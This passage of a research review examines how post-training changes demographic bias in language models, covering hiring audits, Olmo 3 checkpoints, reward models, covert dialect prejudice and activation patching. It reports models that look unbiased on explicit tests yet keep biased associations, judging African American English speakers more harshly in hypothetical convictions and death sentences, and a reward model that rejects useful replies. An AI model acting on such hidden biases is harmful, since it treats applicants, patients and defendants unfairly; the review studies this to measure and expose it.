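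Most of the additional agreement between models had little to do with demographic traits. Bone and colleagues averaged each applicant's callback rate over the eight demographic versions, then correlated these averages between pairs of models. On average, this correlation rose by 0.38 after post-training, while the correlation between the models' demographic gaps rose by only 0.09.

They attribute most of the increase to better judgement of qualifications. Their measures of how well an applicant matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in base models' callback rates and 16.5% in post-trained models'. The share explained by demographic traits rose only from 1.5% to 1.6%. Most of the variation is still unexplained, however, and the models could also have come to share a preference for certain colleges, which the profiles named but the measures of match left out.

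The exclusion rates for the eight demographic groups ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% in the base models and from 12.2% to 21.7% in the post-trained ones. The gap between the highest and lowest rates grew from 5.4 to 9.5 points, which supports Bone and colleagues' conclusion that post-training made exclusion more unequal. But relative inequality fell, since the highest rate was 2.9 times the lowest before post-training and 1.8 times afterwards. Age accounted for much of the difference between groups after post-training, with average rates of 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones.

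The rates also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When models rated one applicant at a time, the exclusion rates ranged from 0.4% to 0.9% for base models and from 47% to 55% for post-trained ones. Post-trained models agreed more than base models in both formats, but the 17.3% figure is not an estimate of how many applicants real employers would exclude.

### Which stage changed Olmo 3's choices

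Bone and colleagues repeated the hiring test on Olmo after each stage of post-training: SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They could do this because the Allen Institute for AI releases a checkpoint after each stage. Testing every checkpoint shows which stage changed the gap, whereas comparing only the base model and the finished assistant does not. The table gives the gaps in percentage points. The last column shows how strongly the model's choices depended on how well an applicant's skills matched the vacancy, and higher numbers mean a stronger effect.

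| Checkpoint | Older applicants | Women | Black applicants | Weight on skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −5.1 | +2.6 | +2.0 | 1.30 |
| After SFT | −10.1 | +2.6 | −0.4 | 1.94 |
| After DPO | −9.4 | +2.3 | −0.2 | 2.27 |
| After RLVR | −9.3 | +2.4 | −0.1 | 2.38 |

The age gap doubled during SFT, growing by 5 points, and barely changed afterwards. The standard errors are 0.4 to 0.5 points, so the increase is far too large to be noise, but the small reduction during DPO could easily be chance. The weight on skills also rose most during SFT, so the model making better use of the profiles might explain both increases. But the weight on skills rose again during DPO without any growth in the age gap, which suggests that something more specific to SFT widened the gap.

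That could be a pattern in the example answers, such as a tendency to praise recent skills or early-career achievements. Bone and colleagues didn't search the examples for one, and they caution against inferring much from a single model. If other developers use similar public datasets for SFT, as Bone and colleagues suggest, such a pattern could explain why the age gap grew in so many models. Testing this would require checkpoints from the other nine developers or a way to repeat their fine-tuning.

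SFT also removed a two-point preference for Black applicants and left the preference for women unchanged, so the same training stage can enlarge one gap in a model without enlarging others.

### The gender of an imagined worker

Olmo 3's post-training had a much larger effect on gender when the task was to invent a person. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak had the 7-billion-parameter version write short narratives about people in 15 occupations. The prompt gave the person's occupation and whether they had attended university, but not their gender. Each of the four checkpoints wrote 2,400 narratives, and a separate language model classified the main character's gender. In a check on narratives with a stated gender, this classifier was right 90.5% of the time.

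The odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times as high after SFT as in the base model, 2.77 times as high after DPO and 3.14 times as high after RLVR. If women were half of the characters in an occupation before post-training, these odds ratios would raise their share to 70% after SFT, 73% after DPO and 76% after RLVR. If women were 10% of the characters at first, their share after RLVR would be 26%.

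The differences between occupations were much larger than the effect of post-training. Compared with an artist, the odds of being a woman were 0.006 times as high for a carpenter and 8.21 times as high for a secretary. If half of the artists were women, fewer than 1% of the carpenters would be, and tripling the odds would raise that to only about 2%. Post-training therefore raised the share of women without making the occupations much less stereotyped.

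The base model already assigned women a larger share than they hold in US labour statistics for nearly all of the 84 occupations from which Gadhia and colleagues chose their 15. Post-training moved the model further from the real workforce in most occupations, but not in the most male-dominated ones. Labour statistics are only a reference point here, since fictional characters don't have to match the workforce.

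The increase in female characters from the base model to the SFT checkpoint could be partly due to a difference in prompts. The post-trained checkpoints received an instruction to think of someone and write about them. The base model received similar text in the first person, followed by the opening words of the narrative to continue. If the instruction alone led to more female characters, that increase would look like an effect of SFT in this comparison.

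The three post-trained checkpoints all received the same prompts, so comparing them avoids this problem. From SFT to RLVR, the odds rose by a factor of about 1.4 (3.14 divided by 2.31). But the confidence interval for DPO, 1.65 to 4.65, includes the estimates for both other stages. The steady rise is suggestive, but the largest increase coincided with the change of prompt.

Bone and colleagues' comparison is better controlled. Both versions of a model received the same prompt, and *λ* compares one group with another, so anything that affects older and younger applicants equally cancels out. Gadhia and colleagues used a similar control in a second test, in which the prompt stated the character's gender.

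In that test, which measured portrayal rather than decisions, the base model's narratives about women varied slightly more in content than those about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. After SFT, the narratives about men varied more, by about 0.5 standard deviations, and a gap of similar size remained after the later stages. Post-training also made the narratives less positive, but the drop was smaller for those about women.

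During post-training, the odds that a character Olmo created was female roughly tripled, but the preference for hiring women stayed between 2.3 and 2.6 points. The hiring test used a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, so size might explain part of the difference. Researchers could check this by running both tests on the same checkpoints.

### Tracing the change to fine-tuning data

Because the Allen Institute publishes its fine-tuning examples, Gadhia and colleagues could check whether those examples mention women more than men. In about 2.1 million examples, they counted 2.41 million female words, such as "she" and "mother", and 2.24 million male ones. That 7.7% difference is far too small to explain why the odds of a female character more than doubled. Mentions of most of the 15 occupations were more often male than female.

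These counts don't rule out the fine-tuning data as the cause. The audit of occupations covered only the users' side of the examples, whereas SFT mainly teaches a model to produce the answers. A few thousand short stories with female protagonists could also influence a storytelling task more than millions of other examples, but they would hardly change the total. A better audit would find the answers that most resemble the test narratives and tally the genders of their main characters.

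Thaler and colleagues found a similarly puzzling result in the first generation of OLMo. The base version underrepresented women relative to the US workforce, the SFT version was more balanced, and the final version overrepresented women in most occupations. Yet 61% of the gendered words in the SFT data were male. That was more balanced than the pretraining corpus, which may explain some of the increase in women after SFT, but it can't explain why the final version overrepresented them. In the preference data used in the final stage, the preferred answers were less male-dominated than the rejected ones, so preference training may have added to the increase.

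The final version was closer to an even gender split than the base model in some occupations and further from it in others. In construction, the gap from an even split fell from 43 points in the base model to 23 in the final version. In healthcare support, it rose from 2 points to 37. Raising the share of women in every occupation reduces the imbalance in jobs that the model gives mostly to men and increases it in jobs that the model already divides equally. This study also used different prompts for the base model, so we can't tell from it how much of the first increase came from SFT.

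### Stereotypes that barely change

Yahia and colleagues avoided prompts by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences in a pair. This works as well for a base model as for an assistant, since neither has to follow an instruction. In OLMo 2, the overall scores stayed nearly level through mid-training, SFT, DPO and RLVR.

Yahia and colleagues also measured how strongly three small models preferred the stereotyped sentence. Post-training strengthened the preference for stereotypes about professions by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, but weakened it by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. Preferences for racial stereotypes weakened slightly in all three models. Gender stereotypes were the strongest of the three types before and after post-training.

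These results fit the view that post-training changes how a model uses an association more than it changes the association itself. However, a bare sentence looks more like pretraining text than a user's request, so this test may miss changes that appear only when the model acts as an assistant. The models also had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the test doesn't involve a decision.

### What a base model has already learned

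The first OLMo's base version generated a smaller share of female characters than the share of women in the workforce, while Olmo 3's base version generated a larger one. The studies used different prompts and ways of classifying gender, which could explain some of the difference. Olmo 3's mid-training data, which included text generated by other developers' AI assistants, may also have contributed.

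If those assistants preferred female characters, researchers comparing Olmo 3's base and post-trained versions would attribute to pretraining a preference that began in another developer's post-training. The two-point preference for women in Bone and colleagues' base models could also have begun that way. Researchers could check this in Olmo 3 by running both tests on checkpoints from before and after mid-training.

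## What preference training may hide, keep or add

The mathematics of preference training allows it to affect a decision gap in at least three ways. It could hide a prejudice but leave the underlying association intact, keep a bias that the base model already had, or add favouritism towards a group that developers meant to protect.

### From a rater's choice to a changed model

A reward model converts raters' choices into scores. In the usual method, the difference between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. If raters choose the first answer 55% of the time, the difference is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

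Developers then train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from its starting point. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that this training approximates:

*P*_new(*y* | *x*) = *P*_old(*y* | *x*) · exp(*β* · *r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*(*x*)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is an answer and *r* is its score. The constant *β* sets how strongly the scores shift the model away from its starting point, and *Z* makes the probabilities add to one. Training therefore multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(*β* × the difference in their scores).

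Suppose a user asks a model whether to hire a man or an equally qualified woman, and the model initially picks the woman half the time. If raters prefer the answer that names her 55% of the time, that answer's score is 0.2 higher. The trained model then picks her 55% of the time if *β* is 1, and 73% of the time if *β* is 5, so training can magnify a slight preference among raters. If the two answers have equal scores, training doesn't change the odds, so any initial bias remains.

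When the model judges one person at a time, preference training changes the log-odds gap between a male and a female patient only if the reward model's scores favour "emergency room" over "doctor's appointment" by different amounts for the two. That can happen even though no rater sees both patients. For example, raters might more readily accept a mild explanation for a woman's symptoms, and the reward model could learn this from their separate verdicts.

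Such differences come partly from raters' own assumptions and partly from the written guidelines they follow. Under a rule against stereotyping, raters would mark down an answer that generalises about women, but they would have no reason to mark down one that merely ranks one woman below one man. The reward model also starts out as a language model, so it already has associations before it is trained on any ratings. Examples of refusing prejudiced requests, which are usually part of supervised fine-tuning, could also teach the assistant to avoid anything that resembles prejudice against particular groups.

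### Concealment

According to the concealment hypothesis, training removes the prejudice a model expresses when a prompt names a group, but not the associations that affect its answers when the prompt only hints at one. The best-known evidence is *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), which gave 12 models tweets in African American English and Standard American English and compared the probabilities they assigned to various descriptions of the speaker. In one set, the tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up" and another beginning "I am so happy when I wake up".

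In prompts that never mentioned race, GPT-4 associated speakers of African American English most strongly with the adjectives "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompts named African Americans instead, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

Dialect also affected hypothetical verdicts. With a defendant's text as the only evidence, the models chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. For defendants described in the prompt as guilty of murder, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with Standard American English.

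Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model trained without human feedback, to find out what that feedback contributed. They rated how favourable the adjectives each model most strongly associated with a group were, from −2 to 2. The rating for African Americans as a named group rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. The rating for speakers of African American English did not change significantly, going from −1.15 to −1.03.

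That comparison is small, but its reported averages and standard deviations still imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to 0.55 for the change in the dialect rating. The dialect stereotypes may therefore have improved somewhat, but by less than half as much as the stereotypes about the named group.

Hofmann and colleagues also write that models trained with human feedback have stronger covert prejudice, but their test doesn't establish this because the increase was not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 also differed from its predecessor, GPT-3, in more than the added training stage, so other changes could have contributed to the difference.

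More recent research has also found dialect stereotypes in language models. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes an experiment by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji on ten open-weight models. They wrote 260 sets of sentences, each in Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They measured how strongly the models associated each version with words such as "reliable" and "shady" when judging a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate.

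The models associated the dialects with different stereotypes. The Nigerian varieties help separate the effects of race and prestige, because Standard American and African American English differ in both, while the two Nigerian varieties differ mainly in prestige. But the concealment hypothesis predicts more than a dialect stereotype in the finished model. A full test also requires the model's answers to prompts that name the group, and its base version's answers to both kinds of prompt.

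Another dialect experiment contradicts the simplest version of the hypothesis, that training suppresses prejudice whenever a prompt names the group. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three post-trained models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the tweets in African American English more negatively, and the gap grew when the prompt stated which dialect each tweet was in, although the hypothesis predicts that it would shrink.

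The two results may be compatible, because Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people, while Kondapally and colleagues named a way of writing. A model could learn to praise African Americans without learning that their dialect is as good as any other. Kondapally and colleagues also asked about the tweets rather than their authors, and training may discourage a model less from calling a tweet incoherent than from calling a person stupid.

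Kondapally and colleagues also found larger gaps when they gave the model both tweets at once, though other Llama models did not show this consistently. An audit that rates people one at a time could therefore underestimate the bias in a system that ranks them.

### When a model doesn't recognise race

Word-association tests also seem to support concealment. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the word-game experiments, reports that GPT-4 did very well on a standard bias test, correctly answering that there wasn't enough information in 98% of questions where the text didn't support a conclusion about either person. But when it had to write "black" or "white" after each of 16 words, it put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

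Across eight post-trained models, Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes, and weaker bias in decisions. GPT-4, for example, was more likely to recommend a Black candidate for a secretarial job and a White candidate for an executive one. The models refused about 20% of the decision questions and none of the word-association tasks, so post-training seems to have made refusals more likely only for questions that looked sensitive. But Bai and colleagues tested no base models, so their results can't show whether training hid these associations or changed them.

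Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, made that comparison with Llama 3 70B. They wrote 9,232 prompts about stereotypes that link Black people with guilt, weapons and unpleasant things. In some prompts they asked the model directly whether it agreed with such a link, and in others they asked it to pair words. Post-training lowered the rate of biased answers to the direct questions from 49.6% to 8.1%. In the word pairings, where 50% would be neutral, it raised the rate from 64.1% to 91.4%.

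The association grew stronger, so training seems to have done more than conceal it, but "black" and "white" are also colours, and English has many phrases in which black is bad. When Sun and colleagues stated in the prompt that the words meant colours, the post-trained model's rate was 93.6%, almost the same as before. When they replaced the words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the rate fell to 38.5%, which means the model paired the negative words with White people more often than with Black people.

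Sun and colleagues conclude that post-training made the model less likely to read "black" and "white" as races in an ambiguous prompt, so it didn't apply whatever it had learned about avoiding racial bias. They still count the colour pairings as racial bias, because a reader could plausibly read them as racial. On a narrower reading, the 91.4% mostly measures associations with colours, and the names better measure associations with people.

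The drop to 8.1% in openly biased answers may also overstate how much prejudice post-training removed, because a base model that answered at random could produce a rate near 50%. Not every model improved this much. After post-training, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 still gave biased answers to 61.1% of the direct questions.

Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned this smaller model on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as races. Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to about 42%, and biased answers to the direct questions fell from 61.1% to 11.5%. These drops support their explanation that a model has to recognise race before it can avoid racial bias. However, at least some of the examples also mentioned discrimination, such as employers enforcing ethics policies differently for Black and White employees, so the model may have learned to avoid bias partly from that content.

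Dialect fits this explanation better than colour does. A tweet in African American English mentions neither colour nor race, so it may not trigger the caution that a name or an explicit label would. That would explain why GPT-4 could describe African Americans very positively and still describe someone who wrote in their dialect negatively.

The word "concealment" also suggests that the model has a real opinion underneath, and it may not have one. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that psychologists have long debated what word-association tests measure even in people. On one view, the associations reflect statistical regularities in a person's surroundings rather than deep-seated prejudice. If the same is true of a model, post-training changes its answers to some kinds of question, while its other answers still follow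 the word statistics from pretraining.

### Inheritance

A base model's biases can survive preference training in two ways. First, the assistant starts from the base model, so it keeps any bias that the reward model's scores don't penalize. Second, the reward model also starts from a language model, so its scores may reflect what that model learned in pretraining as well as what raters prefer.

Christian and colleagues tested the second possibility by having ten leading reward models score individual words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma tended to give higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while those built on Meta's Llama tended to score words about individual achievement higher, such as "success" and "skills". The underlying language models already differed in the same way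 before they were turned into reward models.

To rule out differences in the preference data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma model, using the same comparisons and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed about the same, even after 77,000 comparisons.

Training on a larger dataset of about 100,000 comparisons largely removed the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, but those built on Qwen still differed from both. Two existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap, possibly because their training method preserves more of the original language model.

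This is strong evidence that reward models inherit preferences, because only the starting model differed. But the preferences concern values, and Christian and colleagues did not test demographic groups. A reward model that scores words about achievement highly might score Joseph's reference letter, which calls him a natural leader, above Kelly's, which praises her teamwork. It would presumably reward "natural leader" in Kelly's letter too, so this preference alone wouldn't create a difference between men and women.

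Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, measured reward models' preferences about groups directly. They gave the models a short context and two possible continuations from StereoSet, one that fitted a stereotype and one that contradicted it, and recorded which one scored higher. One of the most widely used models, Skywork 8B, preferred the anti-stereotypical text in 49% of pairs, which suggests that it is almost neutral. The separate categories tell a different story:

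| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Share in which Skywork 8B preferred the anti-stereotypical text |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

These shares are converted from the log-odds that Ghazaryan and Dönmez report. The five leading models they examined closely mostly followed the same pattern, though the religion results are uncertain because there were so few pairs. In a wider group of 16 reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred text that contradicted them. On race, seven preferred the stereotype and seven preferred the contradicting text.

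A second test gave different results for gender. Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared sentences about workers that were identical except for the pronoun. Skywork 8B preferred the female version in 27% of pairs, while Eurus 7B preferred it in 65%. ArmoRM 8B had almost no preference, so a developer who used only this test would have considered it the least biased. On StereoSet, however, it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models.

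The results also depended on the prompt. An explicit instruction to complete the sentence raised Skywork 8B's preference for female pronouns from 27% to 39%. These tests therefore partly measure how the reward model responds to an unusual request.

Some of the pattern may be inherited from the base model. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that a reward model's base model family predicted its stereotype avoidance better than its rank on a standard benchmark did. But models from one family often share preference data too, so this comparison separates the effects of the base model and the preference data less cleanly than the experiment by Christian and colleagues does. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also did not train any assistants with these reward models, so it's unclear how far the preferences would carry over to an assistant.

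Reward models' treatment of dialect is less clearly inherited from base models. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found that nine base models predicted text in African American English less accurately than the same text in Standard American English. If reward models simply inherited this difficulty, they would consistently score African American English lower. Elle gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in both dialects, with the same correct answers. On average, they gave higher scores to the Standard American English versions of algorithm problems and to the African American English versions of logic and planning problems, though all the effects were small.

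These score differences couldn't change an assistant's behaviour by themselves, because training compares answers to the same prompt. If a reward model adds 0.4 to the score of every answer to a prompt in one dialect, the extra 0.4 cancels out when those answers are compared. The behaviour could change only if the dialect affected which answer scores highest, and a test with one answer per problem can't detect that.

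*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research by Mire and colleagues that is more relevant to training. They found that reward models often give lower scores to text closer to African American English and are about 4% less accurate on it. When the answers being compared differ in dialect, this preference could push an assistant towards writing in Standard American English. It wouldn't necessarily affect how the assistant judges people who write in another dialect.

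### Overcorrection

Overcorrection could happen if training penalised unfairness to one group more reliably than unfairness to another. Suppose raters tend to mark down an answer that rejects a qualified woman, because it might be sexist, but see nothing wrong with one that rejects an equally qualified man. Training on their ratings would then push the assistant towards hiring women, even if it started out neutral and no one intended to favour them.

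Fulgu and Capraro proposed an explanation of this kind for the gender differences they found in GPT-4's answers. They pointed out that efforts to bring women into traditionally male roles have gained more momentum than efforts to bring men into female ones. A model trained to include women might therefore attribute stereotypically masculine sentences to girls more readily than stereotypically feminine ones to boys, and become especially unwilling to accept violence against women. But newer models don't always show both patterns, so a single cause for both looks doubtful.

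The results for names in Sun and colleagues' experiment fit overcorrection better. A model with no racial preference would pair negative words with Black-associated names half the time, but post-trained Llama 3 70B did so only 38.5% of the time. Sun and colleagues don't report the base model's rate for names, though, so this preference may have existed before post-training.

Overcorrection plays a limited role in the comparison of ten model families by Bone and colleagues, which includes base models. Most of the preference for women existed before post-training, and most of the shift towards Black applicants corrected a disadvantage they had in two base models. Overcorrection is more plausible for Nemotron Nano 3, whose preference for women grew sharply, and for Moonlight, which developed a preference for Black applicants.

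The base models may have learned their preference for women from text that other developers' assistants wrote. If so, the preference could be an overcorrection carried over from those earlier assistants. Testing a base model trained only on text from before such assistants existed would help settle this.

The measured bias also depends on the format of the question. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* describes a hiring experiment in which models preferred women when choosing between two equally qualified candidates, but rated men and women about equally when they saw one résumé at a time. If training had simply taught the models to value women's qualifications more highly, the separate ratings should have differed too. The preference may instead act as a tiebreaker, or the rating scale may have been too coarse to show it.

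The reward-model results fit poorly with overcorrection as an explanation for the preference for women. Hiring audits find that preference more consistently than one for Black applicants, yet many reward models favour gender stereotypes, while the highest-ranked ones tend to avoid racial stereotypes. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because some stereotypes are flattering. A reward model that gives higher scores to text describing women as caring and conscientious might push an assistant towards hiring them for some jobs.

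One reward model, InternLM2 7B, seems to avoid stereotypes too strongly. Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave reward models a choice between a stereotypical sentence that followed from the context and an unrelated one. Four of the five leading models chose the relevant sentence in 87% to 95% of pairs, but InternLM2 7B chose the irrelevant one in 56%. A system that used InternLM2 7B's scores to pick the best answer might reject useful replies because they contained a stereotype. But when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, InternLM2 7B behaved like the others.

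Overcorrection would also have to explain why some groups didn't benefit. In the decision tests by Bai and colleagues, models favoured gay candidates but made unfavourable decisions about older managers and disabled people. In Bone and colleagues' comparison, post-training also usually worked against older applicants. A plausible explanation is that developers wrote many training examples about race, gender and sexuality but few about age or disability. Without knowing what the examples contained, though, one could use overcorrection to explain almost any pattern.

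### What developers disclose

Some open developers publish enough to check such explanations, including the judging criteria for Apertus 1.5 and the training examples and checkpoints for Olmo 3. OpenAI and Anthropic have published studies of bias in their own models, but these lack the comparisons needed to distinguish the three hypotheses. OpenAI's study of users' names included no base models, and Anthropic's audit of Claude 2 covered only the finished model.

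A good score on a public bias test doesn't fill this gap. On the test where GPT-4 scored 98%, a model earns points for answering that it doesn't have enough information, but an employer who asks a model to choose between two applicants wants it to pick one. To test for overcorrection, outsiders would need to know what instructions raters received about demographic groups, how many training examples dealt with each group, and the results of the same counterfactual audit before and after each training stage.

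## How a label reaches the decision inside the model

Comparing a model's answers before and after a training stage shows whether they changed, but not how the model arrived at them. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, researchers can also record the numbers the model computes while reading a prompt, alter some of them, and see whether the decision changes.

### Traits as directions

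A language model processes a prompt in layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Mistral 7B, for example, has 32 layers and computes 4,096 activations per token at each layer. Each layer updates a token's activations using those of the tokens before it, so the last token's activations can carry information from the whole prompt. The model computes its answer from the last token's activations.

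A trait such as gender often corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern of increases and decreases across the model's whole list of activations, and usually no single number in that list stands for "woman" or "man". To find the direction, researchers run many prompts about women and many about men, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token, which averaged (4, 2) for women and (1, 6) for men. The difference is (3, −4). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.6, −0.8). A prompt's score along this direction is 0.6 times its first number minus 0.8 times its second. The women's average scores 0.8, the men's scores −4.2, and a new prompt with activations (2, 3) scores −1.2, which is closer to the women's average.

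A model can contain information about a trait and hardly use it. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) tested how well Mistral 7B predicts the survey answers of groups such as Asian Hindus or Democrats under 30. A simple statistical model given 128 numbers from one component of Mistral predicted the groups' real answers with 21% to 31% less error than Mistral itself. Yet naming a different group in the prompt changed Mistral's predictions by less than 2% of their error.

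### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to test whether a model uses the information. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs both and saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt. The researcher then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing its activations at one layer and one token with the saved ones. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, those activations carried information that the model uses to answer. If it doesn't, the information that mattered was elsewhere.

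For a decision gap, the two prompts would be the man's and the woman's versions of a case. Suppose a model sends the man to the emergency room with a probability of 0.9 and the woman with a probability of 0.1. If copying one layer's activations from the man's run into the woman's raises her probability of being sent to 0.7, the patch has closed three quarters of the gap. Outsiders can't try this on the three models in Wong's headache experiment, because the developers don't publish the models' parameters.

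The result of patching depends on the choice of prompts. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) points out that the comparison prompt essentially defines the task being tested. If the names on two résumés differ in both race and popularity, patching copies both differences.

*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that information about a patient's gender is concentrated in the middle layers. Patching it changed the patients that a model invented for some conditions, as well as predictions such as a patient's risk of depression. Information about race was more spread out and harder to manipulate. These results show that gender information influences the predictions, but the influence is not necessarily a mistake, since rates of depression differ between men and women.

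Cues less explicit than a label may take effect at other points in the model. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), patching between prompts written in styles associated with women and with men had the largest effects in the first eight layers. But the measure counts any change in the output, so it can't show whether one style led to worse answers.

*Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) examines three models that had to infer a patient's race from indirect mentions. The models made large errors. A Llama model, for example, classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Intervening on the neurons associated with explicit racial terms stopped all three models from giving their most common wrong answer, while intervening on the neurons associated with indirect cues left some of the bias. However, the models were only guessing a patient's race. A model that stops giving one wrong answer may also still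 give another.

### Swapping activations between a base model and its assistant

Yahia and colleagues used patching to find out whether post-training changes the mechanism behind a stereotype. They took StereoSet's sentence pairs about gender, race and professions, and measured how strongly a model preferred the stereotyped sentence in three runs:

- In the clean run, the model read the sentences normally.
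- In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the word that names the group, so the model could no longer tell reliably which group the sentence was about.
- In the patched run, they kept the noise but restored the original activations at one token and layer.

The share of the preference that comes back is

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the preference is 0.10 in the clean run, 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.08 in the patched run, patching recovers 0.06 of the 0.08 difference between the clean and corrupted runs, or 75%.

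They then took the restored activations from the other version of the model, putting the base model's into the assistant and the assistant's into the base model. In all three families they tested (OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2), these restored the preference about as well as the model's own activations. The same layers and tokens mattered in both versions. Corrupting the group's name also weakened the preference by almost the same amount before and after post-training, differing by at most 0.012 on a scale of length-adjusted log-probabilities.

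This is good evidence that post-training left the mechanism for these stereotypes largely in place. The result may not be specific to stereotypes, because an assistant starts out as a copy of its base model, and the two might represent most words in compatible ways. Running the same swap on sentences unrelated to social groups would test this. The noise also removes all of the model's information about the group, so restoring the activations brings back much more than a stereotype.

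The decision gap could also change even if the mechanism the model uses for sentences stays the same. Post-training could leave an association as it was but teach the model to rely on it more when comparing applicants, as may have happened with Olmo 3's age gap.

### Perceived competence

A model can represent groups differently even when its answers show no difference between them. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for such an internal difference in three small post-trained models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They computed an expertise direction by subtracting the average activations for sentences typical of a novice from the average for sentences typical of an expert. A prompt's position along this direction is its expertise score.

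The models answered 100 questions for each of 20 professions, and each question ended with a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman." The researchers compared the expertise scores across groups, along with the reading level of the answers, measured by sentence length and word difficulty. They expected a model to write more complex text for someone it represented as an expert. Pushing the activations towards the expert end raised the reading level, and pushing them the other way lowered it.

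The score was also higher for adults than for children, and higher for users who worked in the relevant profession, both of which make sense. But it varied with traits that should have been irrelevant. Gemma 2 2B had higher scores for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma 2 9B had high scores for Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The reading level barely changed with race or gender, but it did change with income.

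The evidence on race and gender is less clear than that on income. In their text, Fuentes and Mueller describe systematic differences, but the caption to their main chart reports no significant differences by gender or race, though it may refer only to reading level. Stating the user's profession narrowed the gaps in expertise scores in two of the models and often widened them in Gemma 2 9B.

They also tested the expertise direction on hiring, using 111 résumés for an information technology job. The table shows the share of applicants each model would hire when the researchers pushed its activations either way along this direction.

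| Model | Pushed towards novice | No push | Pushed towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The direction can therefore influence hiring. However, hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups, even though the internal scores did. Llama's scores are also hard to interpret, because it often rejected applicants with higher expertise scores than those it accepted. Its choices between ordinary résumés must depend largely on something else.

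### Why a test of answers can miss an internal difference

A yes-or-no answer hides any shift that doesn't cross the threshold, as in Havinga's loan example. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.3% of the applicants in the expertise experiment, which left little room for a name to change the outcome.

The test may also measure the wrong part of the answer. A model could give a woman more basic advice in sentences of the same length and difficulty, and a reading-level formula would not detect the difference.

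Another possibility is that later layers cancel out the difference. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a White applicant. The model approved both groups at similar rates, yet the average difference between its activations for the two groups grew from layer to layer until just before the end.

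They then added this average difference back into the activations, which at some layers reversed nearly all the affected decisions. Shifting applications with White-associated names towards the Black average changed many decisions, while shifting those with Black-associated names towards the White average changed few. In Qwen2.5 14B, the second shift changed more decisions than the first, so the two models don't seem to share the same hidden bias.

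Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied the average difference by between 5 and 40 before adding it. The names had already produced the difference at its natural size, and approval rates were equal. The experiment therefore shows that the model could base a decision on this information, but not that it does so when it reads an ordinary application. An internal difference is a good reason to test a model on more borderline cases and in other formats, but it harms an applicant only if it affects the decision.

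### Removing the race and gender directions

If a decision gap depends on the model's representation of race, removing that representation should close the gap. Karvonen and Marks tried this on the open models in their hiring audit, where realistic company details had produced gaps of up to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants.

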